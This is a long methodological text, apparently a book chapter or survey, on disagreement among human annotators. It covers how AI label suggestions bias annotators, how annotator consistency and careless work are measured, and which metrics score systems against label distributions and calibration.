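Evaluators sometimes deliberately give up independence by having a model suggest labels for people to review. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators that measured how these suggestions affect the labels. The main task was to label 200 quotes from New York community discussions about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic, using a list of 20 themes. One group saw no suggestions. Others saw a model's suggested themes as text below the quote, with or without a note that they came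 from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote under each condition.

The researchers then scored the model that had made the suggestions against each group's majority labels. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a model misses themes or wrongly adds them.

| Model | F1 against unassisted labels | F1 against labels made with its own suggestions |
|---|---|---|
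| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' own labels were the same in both columns, so the whole improvement came from the answer key. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, that share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. Annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence, but they didn't work faster.

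The suggestions would also have changed an analyst's conclusions. Unassisted annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19.

Assisted labels aren't necessarily worse. Annotators can easily overlook a theme in a list of 20, and a suggestion may remind them of one that applies. Newer models may also make better suggestions than GPT-4 did. But an evaluator can't use assisted labels to find out whether a model agrees with people, because the model has already influenced those people. Agreement between annotators can also overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestions, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias in the Loop*.

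Beck and colleagues also show that the work each answer requires affects which answers people give. They had 2,784 people check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports, a task with right answers. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. An evaluator who asks for a reason only when someone chooses "partly answers" would probably get fewer of those labels, so asking for a reason with every label is safer.

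A model can still help after annotators have recorded their own labels. For *WhoSaidIt*, a multilingual dataset about what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators recorded their first judgements before seeing the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports that the output included some labels people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. An evaluator who uses this method should store the first and second labels separately and test the model against the first ones.

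### Identifiers and reasons

The annotator identifier can be an arbitrary code, and it takes almost no storage space. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether the four people who said "partly answers" on B are among the five who said "answers" on D. If they are, some annotators are probably judging replies by their content throughout. If they aren't, the two splits may have different causes. Matching repeated answers to the original ones also requires the codes.

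Annotators should write their reasons when they choose their labels, because an explanation they produce later may not be the real one. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used such reasons to separate mistakes from real differences without a gold label. They studied 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference that earlier annotators had disagreed about. The possible labels were entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction, and neutral (neither).

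Four annotators, all with training in computational linguistics, worked in two rounds:

1. Each annotator gave every item one or more labels, in effect a response set, and wrote one sentence explaining each label. They could also say that they didn't know. This produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

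Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error on an item if none of the annotators who gave it stood by their own explanation in the second round. Annotators therefore judge their own labels, and a label isn't counted as an error just because few of them chose it.

In one item, the first sentence was that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, one chose contradiction, and two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price. In the second round, the annotators who had chosen entailment and contradiction both rejected their own explanations, which left only neutral.

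A stricter check passes a pair if at least two of the other three annotators approve it. In the table, Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement corrected for chance.

| | First round | Approved by its own author | Approved by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label–explanation pairs | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
| Different labels, summed over items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
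| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The annotators later judged 129 of their own 878 labels (about 15%) to be errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items. That figure must include items where an annotator rejected an explanation but the label was kept, since 129 wrong labels can't be spread over 188 items. Removing the errors leaves an average of 1.5 labels per item, so errors and real differences each account for a good deal of the original disagreement.

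The study suggests that deleting rare labels would be a poor way to save the time a second round takes (about 15 hours per person here). In an earlier project, 100 crowd workers had labelled each of the same items. Of the 100 labels in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data that had the least support from those workers, only 35 were errors. Deleting all 100 would have removed mostly labels that an annotator still defended.

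The second round also has weaknesses. Annotators read other people's explanations while reviewing their own, so some may have been persuaded to abandon a reasonable reading. Others may have defended a mistake. When annotators approve their own labels, this shows that they still hold the view, not that the view is a good one. Because earlier annotators had disagreed about every item, the 15% error rate may not apply to ordinary data.

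An evaluator could use the same method on reply B. Suppose three of the four people who said "partly answers" pointed to general advice at the end of the reply, while the fourth had confused B with another reply and withdrew the label. That would leave six votes for "refuses" and three for "partly answers". The evaluator shouldn't count the withdrawn vote as a seventh "refuses", because the fourth person never said that, but could ask that person to label B again.

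### Asking the same person twice

The other way to look for mistakes without a gold label is to have annotators label the same items again. An annotator who gives an item one label in March and another in April can't have been reporting a settled view both times. Researchers seldom check for this. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how consistent individual annotators were. In many of those, annotators saw the repeated items within a single session, when they may have remembered their earlier labels.

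Abercrombie and colleagues ran two rounds of the same four labeling tasks, two weeks apart. Sixteen crowd workers completed both rounds. Each task had 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

| Task | Two people gave the same label | One person gave the same label twice |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
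| Anaphora (whether a word refers to something) | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People changed about a quarter of their answers. Even the most consistent person changed 18.5%, so a few careless workers can't account for this. But the items were disputed, so the rate should be lower for clear cases like reply A.

The two columns are more informative together. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a post is offensive, let $p_i$ be the probability that annotator *i* says yes to a given item on any one occasion. If the two occasions are independent, the average self-agreement of annotators *i* and *j*, minus their agreement with each other, is

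$$(p_i - p_j)^2$$

The gap between the columns measures how much people's stable tendencies differ. If everyone were equally likely to give each label to a given item, the gap would be zero, however much they disagreed. For offensive language, two people disagreed 31.7% of the time and one person disagreed with their own earlier answer 25.6% of the time, so stable differences between people account for only about six points. The gap is larger for language inference, at 14 points, though that task has three labels and the formula needs a term for each.

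Much of the disagreement in these data would have appeared even if the researchers had asked one person the same questions many times, so a split doesn't always reflect a difference of perspective. Even a careful annotator can waver over an unclear item, and a 6/4/0 split could come from ten people who are each unsure rather than from six who hold one view and four who hold another.

Abercrombie and colleagues propose a matrix that crosses the two kinds of agreement:

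| | Different people disagree | Different people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each person repeats their answer | Subjective: people hold different, settled views | Straightforward |
| People change their answers | Ambiguous or difficult, or poor work | Systematic errors, or views that changed over time |

Of Abercrombie and colleagues' 200 items, 40% fell in the straightforward cell, 36.5% in the ambiguous cell and 14.5% in the subjective cell. To check whether these labels fit the items, two researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement figures, and Abercrombie and colleagues say that the experiments failed to validate the matrix.

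The check was weak, however. The two researchers' agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.47 on language inference to 0.02 on anaphora, and classifications that unreliable would match the matrix poorly even if it were right. For now, the matrix is a reasonable way to choose which items to reread, but an item's cell doesn't establish why people disagreed about it.

Evaluators can check both consistency and attention by mixing repeated items with catch items, whose right answer is obvious. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. The catch items were pairs of identical responses. Annotators gave 46 of the 48 catch ratings the maximum score, so they were paying attention. They still changed eight of the 24 repeated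 ratings of overall similarity, though never by more than one point. These numbers are small, but they suggest that attentive people waver between neighbouring points on a scale.

Weak preferences are especially unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found that people did not reliably repeat "slightly better" judgements, and tested models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". This makes the test cleaner, but developers learn little from it about how models perform on close calls.

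A changed answer can also be an improvement, because annotators learn as they work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes annotators who became faster, more confident and more detailed in their observations as they labelled attempts at social influence. If annotators are still learning the task, an evaluator should give them a practice batch first, so that the repeated labels don't measure learning as well as inconsistency.

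### A model of four sources of variation

Chew and colleagues give these different kinds of disagreement separate terms in one model. For annotator *i*, item *j* and occasion *t*, the label depends on

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the reading of the item that annotators share, and *f* turns the terms into a probability for each label. The other four terms are reasons why a label might depart from that reading:

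- Item difficulty, $\beta_j$, affects everyone who labels the item. A long, rambling reply is hard for any annotator to classify.
- Annotator tendency, $\rho_i$, follows one person across all items. Somebody may be quick to see refusals everywhere, or may lack the medical knowledge to recognise an answer.
- Passing noise, $\sigma_{ijt}$, belongs to one person on one occasion, for example because they were tired or distracted.
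- Stable interpretive difference, $\delta_{ij}$, is how one person's settled reading of this particular item departs from the shared one. On reply D, an annotator who judges by content would say "answers" today and again next month.

Only the last of these is a difference in which label the annotators believe is right. If it is zero for everyone, the model reduces to the conventional one with a single true label.

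The design of the annotation project determines which terms an evaluator can estimate. The evaluator needs several annotators per item to estimate difficulty, and many items per annotator to estimate each person's tendency. To separate passing noise from stable interpretation, the evaluator also needs the same person to label the same item again. If each of the ten annotators had labeled D only once, no statistical method could show whether the five who said "answers" would say so again.

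Chew and colleagues applied the model to the VariErr data. They first assumed that each item had one true label, the one whose explanations had gained the most approval, and counted any other label as an error. The odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the others (odds ratio 9.05, 95% confidence interval 7.31 to 11.20). For a typical annotator, this means the probability of an error rose from roughly 6% to 35%.

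This result is weaker than it looks because ambiguity was derived from the labels. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators had judged more than one of its labels valid. If an item has two valid labels, anyone who gave the less popular one made an "error" by definition, so a strong link between ambiguity and error is largely built in. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is descriptive and doesn't show that ambiguity causes errors. Text features that an evaluator could measure in advance, such as sentence length and shared words, predicted almost nothing.

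The estimate of passing noise has a similar problem. VariErr's annotators labelled each item only once, so Chew and colleagues had no repeated labels to compare. Instead, they coded each label as correct or incorrect in two ways, one of which took the explanation into account, and treated the two codings as two occasions. Comparing two codings of the same label can't show whether passing conditions such as tiredness affected the annotator.

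Chew and colleagues then redefined an error as a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected. Under this definition, ambiguous items had lower odds of error (an odds ratio of 0.68), which they take as a sign that annotators found their own choices on those items coherent. This result, too, is partly built into the definitions, because an annotator who stands by a dissenting label helps make the item count as ambiguous.

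They use the second-round reviews to test for one shared truth. The test estimates how much a reviewer's chance of approving a label depends on the item, the label's author, the reviewer, and the particular pairing of author and reviewer.

| Source of variation in approval | Variance |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of author and reviewer | 0.23 |
| Author | 0.02 |

If everyone were aiming at one shared truth, approval should depend mainly on the item, since some items would be hard for everybody. But the item accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the table. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth.

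The test gives grounds to doubt that item difficulty explains all the disagreement in VariErr, but it doesn't establish that several labels are equally right. In the pattern Chew and colleagues set out for individual truths, authors and pairings should matter much more than items, but the figures for authors and pairings are the two smallest. The largest figure shows that some reviewers approve more labels than others, which could simply mean that they are less strict. There were only four annotators, and four of the 16 pairings are people reviewing their own work, so some of the pairing effect may come from people favouring their own explanations. Chew and colleagues add that two people may consistently approve each other's labels because they share a shortcut or the same training.

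### Does keeping disagreement excuse careless work?

If any disagreement can count as a perspective, even random clicks can't be counted as mistakes, and evaluators can use this to excuse bad data. Careless labelling was a practical problem for *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), which had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement in the first two batches was well below what the researchers expected, and they found that several of the busiest workers hadn't been reading the posts. All the workers had met the usual requirements of at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate.

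The researchers identified the unreliable workers by checking how often each one matched the majority of the other seven people who had labelled the same post. After they removed those workers and had the posts labelled again, agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the other. This method suited their data because most posts clearly belonged under "neither".

On items that divide people, the same method can lead an evaluator to remove the wrong annotators. Someone who clicks "refuses" on all four replies without reading them matches the most common label on A, B and C. A careful annotator who labels A "refuses", B and C "partly answers" and D "answers" matches it only on A. An evaluator who removed whoever matched the most common label least often would drop the careful annotator and keep the one who read nothing.

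In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in real data. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified careless annotators through several checks. One contained 123 people's ratings of harmful language, and 19 of those people were careless. The other contained survey answers from 207 crowd workers, 40 of them careless. Fleisig and colleagues scored every annotator with three standard measures of reliability and removed those with the lowest scores.

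The measures worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators. When they removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators, because the measures were removing people who disagreed. Most careless annotators had answer patterns like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. Of the three measures, the one from Aroyo and Welty's work on keeping disagreement reduced the variety of labels fastest. Two datasets are too few to set an exact cut-off, and the original checks may have misjudged some people, but the results clearly favour removing only a small share of annotators.

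Evaluators can remove annotators on evidence other than disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues suggest recording how long annotators spend and including test items that have an unambiguous correct label. Reply A could be a test item, since anyone who labels it "answers" probably hasn't read it. But the person who always clicks "refuses" would pass that test, so the evaluator also needs an item that is plainly an answer.

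When the evaluator knows which groups the annotators belong to, a statistical model can help too. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts the hidden-truth approach so that each group of annotators can have its own true label for an item. The model treats a dissenting label as real variation if the annotator's group usually shares it, and as noise otherwise. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that allows only one true label per item.

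Those simulated annotators followed the same assumption as Ivey and colleagues' model, that everybody in a group agrees unless they are careless. Members of real groups disagree with each other, and the model would count a thoughtful person who differs from their own group as unreliable. It also needs a code identifying who gave each label, which many published datasets don't include.

Whatever method evaluators use, they should mark labels as removed and record the reason, rather than delete them. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study but could use only two, mostly because the others had no usable record of which annotators were careless.

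## Scoring a system against the distribution of labels

Dividing reply B's counts of 6/4/0 by ten gives its label distribution, or soft label, of (0.6, 0.4, 0). A program that labels replies can also produce a distribution. A trained classifier normally calculates a probability for each label before it outputs the most probable one. With a language model, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. The evaluator then scores the program by how far its distribution is from the annotators'.

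Suppose system X gives B the probabilities (0.55, 0.45, 0) and system Y gives it (1, 0, 0). Both give the highest probability to "refuses", the label most annotators chose, so majority-vote accuracy counts both as correct. But X's probabilities are within five percentage points of the annotators' split, while Y gives zero probability to "partly answers", which four people chose.

### Measures of distance

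In this table, $p_k$ is the share of people who chose label *k*, $q_k$ is the system's probability for it, and $a_k$ is the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses base-2 logarithms, which keep it between 0 and 1. The other logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Formula | X on reply B | Y on reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | $\sum_k \lvert p_k - q_k \rvert$ | 0.10 | 0.80 |
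| Total variation distance | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert p_k - q_k \rvert$ | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Squared distance | $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$ | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, people to system | $\sum_k p_k \ln (p_k/q_k)$ | 0.005 | infinite |
| Cross-entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$ | 0.678 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 (p_k/a_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 (q_k/a_k)$ | 0.002 | 0.236 |

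Total variation distance is the easiest to interpret. It is the smallest share of labels that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, so Y would be right about B if 40% of the annotators had answered differently. But a system with one 40-point error gets the same total penalty as a system with 5-point errors on eight items.

Squared distance separates those two systems, because Y's shares are eight times as far off as X's and its squared distance is 64 times as large. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses this measure under the name "soft Brier score" because it is particularly sensitive to overconfident predictions. However, it gives little weight to errors on rare labels. If 2% of people thought B answered the question, and a system moved that 2% to another label, the squared distance would be only 0.0008.

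The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much more surprising people's labels would be to someone who relied on the system's probabilities than to someone who knew the real shares. Y gave "partly answers" a probability of zero, but four of the ten labels were "partly answers", so the divergence is infinite. One such item makes the average for a whole dataset infinite.

Evaluators avoid this by smoothing, which means giving every label a little probability, but the score then depends on how much they give. Changing Y's output to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives a divergence of 1.18, while changing it to (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) gives 2.09. The score also depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured. From Y to the people, it is 0.51 without smoothing.

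Cross-entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus the entropy of people's labels, which measures how divided they are. On a fixed set of items, the entropy is the same for every system, so cross-entropy and the divergence rank systems identically. But even a perfect prediction scores 0.673 on B, while a system that wrongly predicted a 6/4 split on the unanimous reply A would get 0.511, which looks better (lower is better). Cross-entropy scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

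The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it is symmetric and always finite, but it also makes moderate errors look small. Xu and Jurgens cite Rizzi and colleagues (2024), who found that cross-entropy, and to a lesser extent the divergences, can lack desirable properties such as symmetry and fair penalties.

### The error from asking few people

All of these scores compare a system with ten particular people, and ten others from the same population might have split 7/3 or 5/5 on B.

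Suppose the evaluator draws *m* annotators at random from a population in which a share $p_k$ would choose label *k*. The share of annotators who choose it, $\hat{p}_k$, is correct on average and has a variance of $p_k(1-p_k)/m$. Adding up the variances for all the labels gives the expected squared distance between the annotators and the population:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k (\hat{p}_k - p_k)^2 = \sum_k \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{m} = \frac{1-\sum_k p_k^2}{m}$$

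The last step works because the shares add up to one. For B with ten annotators, the result is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/10 = 0.048. This calculation treats the observed shares as the population's, which slightly understates the error. Dividing by nine instead of ten corrects this and gives 0.053.

So a system that knew the population's exact shares would still score about 0.05 on average. X's 0.005 is a tenth of that, and an evaluator can't tell it from a perfect score. If 60% of the population sees B as a refusal, a system that predicts exactly 60% will score 0.02 or worse about three times in four. But ten labels are enough to reject Y, unless all four people who said "partly answers" made a mistake.

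The formula gives zero for reply A, which is too optimistic. Even if 26% of the population disagreed, ten annotators would all choose "refuses" about 5% of the time.

Evaluators can still compare systems on items with few labels, because sampling adds the same expected amount to every system's squared distance and the random errors average out over many items. Showing that X is worse than a system with exactly the right shares, by a gap of two standard errors, would take about 1,500 labels. These could come from 1,500 people labeling B, or from ten people labeling each of 150 similar replies, if X is off by five points on all of them.

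Manhattan distance and total variation can favor a system that predicts the wrong shares when each item has few labels. Suppose 10% of a population would call a comment ironic, and five annotators label it. A system that predicts 10% has an expected total variation distance of 0.118 from the annotators' labels. A system that predicts 0% scores better, at 0.100, because most groups of five include nobody who sees irony. With squared distance or cross-entropy, the true shares have the best expected score even if each item has only one label. An evaluator with few labels per item should therefore rank systems by one of those two, and can also report total variation for readers who want a number they can interpret.

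### ChaosNLI

Asking more people reduces sampling error. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. With 100 annotators, the expected squared distance for a split like B's falls to about 0.005.

The ChaosNLI dataset has two kinds of item. About two thirds are sentence pairs for natural language inference, taken from the SNLI and MNLI datasets. Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. In the other 1,532 items, people read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two events better explains how the beginning led to the end.

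The researchers checked workers' labels with catch items. To find these, they collected 50 labels for each item in a separate group and kept the items on which over 95% of people agreed. Workers had to label five catch items correctly before they could start, and about 40% failed this test for the inference pairs. After that, roughly one item in ten was a catch item, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75%.

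The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, annotators judged whether the description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones implies that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said it did, but 93 of the 100 new ones said the text doesn't settle it. The rates of change are high because the researchers chose pairs on which the original vote was close. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the full MNLI development set.

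Nie and colleagues then tested nine language models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They had another 100 people label 200 items from each part of the dataset to find out what score was achievable.

| | Second group of 100 people | Best model | Equal probability for every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story items | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
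| SNLI pairs | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| MNLI pairs | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

On the MNLI pairs, no model scored better than a baseline that gives every label the same probability. Accuracy predicted these results poorly. DistilBERT had the lowest accuracy on both sets of inference pairs but the best Kullback–Leibler score of any model. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

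These models are old and were not designed to predict a spread of opinion, so the table doesn't show what current systems can do. The figures for the second group of people will stay useful longer because they give later evaluators a realistic target. Researchers have since also used ChaosNLI to test panels of language models as judges. ChaosNLI's workers had to choose a single category even when they were unsure, so the labels don't show how many people would also have accepted another answer, which is what acceptability rates measure.

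### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

The Learning with Disagreements competitions gave researchers common datasets and scoring rules. The first, in 2021, combined six datasets of text and images. More than 100 teams downloaded them, but few submitted results. The second, in 2023, covered only subjective tasks such as detecting misogyny and hate speech, and 30 groups submitted predictions. It scored predicted distributions with cross-entropy and majority labels with F1. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) concluded that how best to evaluate systems on such tasks needed more thought.

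For the third edition, in 2025, the organisers dropped F1 and, citing Rizzi and colleagues' criticisms, replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for datasets with separate categories and Wasserstein distance for datasets with rating scales. Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount of probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves along the scale. If "refuses", "partly answers" and "answers" form a scale, Y has to move 40% of its probability by one step to match the annotators of B, a distance of 0.4. A system that gave (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) would have to move 40% by two steps, a distance of 0.8. The Manhattan distance is 0.8 for both systems.

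In the 2025 competition's second task, systems predicted each annotator's label. The organisers scored this by the share of wrong predictions or, for rating scales, by the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings as a fraction of the scale. This can give a very different result from scoring the distribution. On reply D, a system would match the distribution perfectly but get every annotator wrong if it predicted "refuses" for the five people who said "answers" and "answers" for the five who said "refuses".

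Fifteen teams took part. The table, based on the results in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a cell.

| Dataset | Distribution: best / baseline | Individual annotators: best / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Irony (9 languages, 506 annotators) | 0.42 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
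| Sarcasm (872 annotators) | 0.75 / 1.17 | 0.16 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase (4 annotators) | 0.98 / 3.23 | 0.08 / 0.36 |
| Language inference (4 annotators) | 0.23 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.35 |

Sampling error probably accounts for a good part of the apparent weakness of the irony results. Each item has about five labels on average. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, even a system that predicted exactly 30% would have an expected Manhattan distance of about 0.35 from the labels of five annotators, so the best team's 0.42 may be closer to the lowest achievable distance than it seems. The metric also gives teams a reason to round their predictions towards unanimity. One team that tied for first place on this dataset had trained its system to minimise Manhattan distance directly.

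The gains were much larger on paraphrase and inference, where the same four people labelled every item and wrote explanations. The three leading teams on individual predictions gave those explanations to their systems, so their error rates may not carry over to items without explanations.

The top three teams overall all predicted each annotator's label first and then combined the predictions into a distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed team's approach, which was to show a language model examples of an annotator's past labels and have it predict that person's label for a new item. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal and that demographic information made almost no difference, though another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the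 test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well any of these systems would predict the judgements of new people.

### Metrics from fuzzy sets

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, looked for a score that would be as easy to read as accuracy. They borrowed an idea from the analysis of satellite images, where one patch of ground can be partly water and partly land. In fuzzy set theory, an item can belong to a category to some degree, and the degree here is the share of people who chose the label. The overlap between people and system on each label is the smaller of the two shares. Soft accuracy adds up the overlaps and averages them over *N* items:

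$$\text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k \min(p_{ik}, q_{ik})$$

On B, X scores 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95 and Y scores 0.60. If annotators are unanimous and the system is certain, the score is ordinary accuracy. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) had already used fuzzy sets to define soft versions of precision and recall.

When each person gives one label, soft accuracy is one minus the total variation distance. It is easier to read than Manhattan distance, but it ranks systems in the same order and has the same flaw when there are few annotators. The fuzzy-set approach is more useful when annotators can choose several labels, because the shares then no longer add up to one. Kurniawan and colleagues propose a soft micro F1 score for this case, which is twice the total overlap divided by the sum of all the shares from both the annotators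 and the system.

They also prove that one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a score that other researchers use, is never lower than soft accuracy. If people split 50/50 and a system predicts 20/80, soft accuracy is 0.70 and the Jensen–Shannon score is 0.93. On a legal dataset with 33 labels, a model trained on majority labels got 0.645 on soft micro F1 and 0.985 on the Jensen–Shannon score, so someone who saw only the Jensen–Shannon score might think there was nothing left to improve.

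The study then compared 14 training methods on six datasets, using a smaller and a larger language model. Two of the simplest methods did best. One trains the model to predict the label distribution, and the other repeats each item in the training data once for every label it received. Both did substantially better than training on majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Training a model on one of the new metrics usually gave no advantage, even when that metric was also used for scoring.

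To find out which metrics match expert judgement, Kurniawan and colleagues had 18 practising lawyers compare pairs of predictions about which areas of law applied to a request for legal help. They used the roughly 1,200 comparisons to rank the training methods, then calculated how strongly each metric's scores correlated with this ranking.

| Metric | Smaller model (RoBERTa) | Larger model (Llama 3 8B) |
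|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Jensen–Shannon score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary micro F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that soft micro F1 and the Jensen–Shannon score are among the best metrics available, but the evidence is thin. On the smaller model, ordinary F1 did about as well as the soft version and better than the Jensen–Shannon score. On the larger model, none of the correlations was statistically significant. The test also used a single private dataset, as they acknowledge. Their metrics are worth using because people can understand them, but the lawyers' comparisons don't show that the metrics are more accurate than the alternatives.

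### Calibration when people disagree

Someone who relies on a system's labels may also want to know how far to trust its confidence. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this test penalises systems for predicting disagreement correctly. Suppose a system labels 100 replies like B and predicts people's shares perfectly. For every reply, it gives "refuses" 60%, and "refuses" is the majority label. It is 60% confident and 100% accurate, so its calibration error is 0.40. The system could remove that error only by raising its confidence to 100%, which would turn it into system Y.

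The same thing happened with real data. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, predictions copied from people's actual shares had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa's was only 0.14. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the system with people item by item, in three ways:

- The total variation distance between the two distributions is the strictest.
- The difference in entropy shows whether the system is as undecided as people are divided, but (0.4, 0.6, 0) would pass on reply B with the labels the wrong way round.
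- The ranking score checks whether the system puts the labels in the same order as people do, but (0.98, 0.02, 0) would pass on B.

Their experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on the old measure but only slightly on the new one. Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration by making all of a model's probabilities less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the distribution of people's labels almost exactly.

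Baan and colleagues call total variation a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities get the best expected score. This doesn't hold when each item has only a few labels, as the irony example showed, though the problem is small with ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item. They acknowledge that their approach needs many labels per item, which most datasets don't have.

Later researchers have measured calibration against the distribution of people's labels. Soft calibration error checks whether, among items to which a system gives a probability of 60%, about 60% of people's labels agree. But a system can be perfectly calibrated by this measure without distinguishing A from D. Annotators chose "refuses" 25 times out of 40 across the four replies, so a system could achieve this by giving every reply a 62.5% probability of "refuses".

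*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) reports several measures that assess different things. Five people judged whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration contained an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. In one tweet, the writer rejected the vaccine because they wanted to have babies, which assumes that the vaccine causes infertility.

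Pastor and Oostdijk point out that a model can score well on disputed tweets by giving every tweet a probability near 0.5. To catch this, they measure how far apart the model's probabilities are for tweets that all five annotators called enthymemes and tweets that none did. They also check whether the model is least certain about the tweets annotators disagree on most.

A new model predicts both the likely share of annotators' votes and a confidence level for that share. Most classifiers output a single probability, and 0.6 could mean either a predicted 60/40 split or high uncertainty about how people will vote. The table compares the new model with one trained on ordinary soft labels.

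| | Soft-label model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against majority labels | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| Soft calibration error | 0.114 | 0.017 |
| Gap between unanimous "yes" and "no" tweets | 0.188 | 0.286 |
| Correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement | 0.172 | 0.282 |

The two models have nearly the same F1, but the new one is better on every measure of disagreement. It still falls far short of an ideal model, which would have a gap of 1 between the unanimous groups.

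Soft labels seem to help most when the data is ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that soft labels improved accuracy more on a dataset with many ambiguous items than on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with very reliable labels.

### Contested and unanimous items

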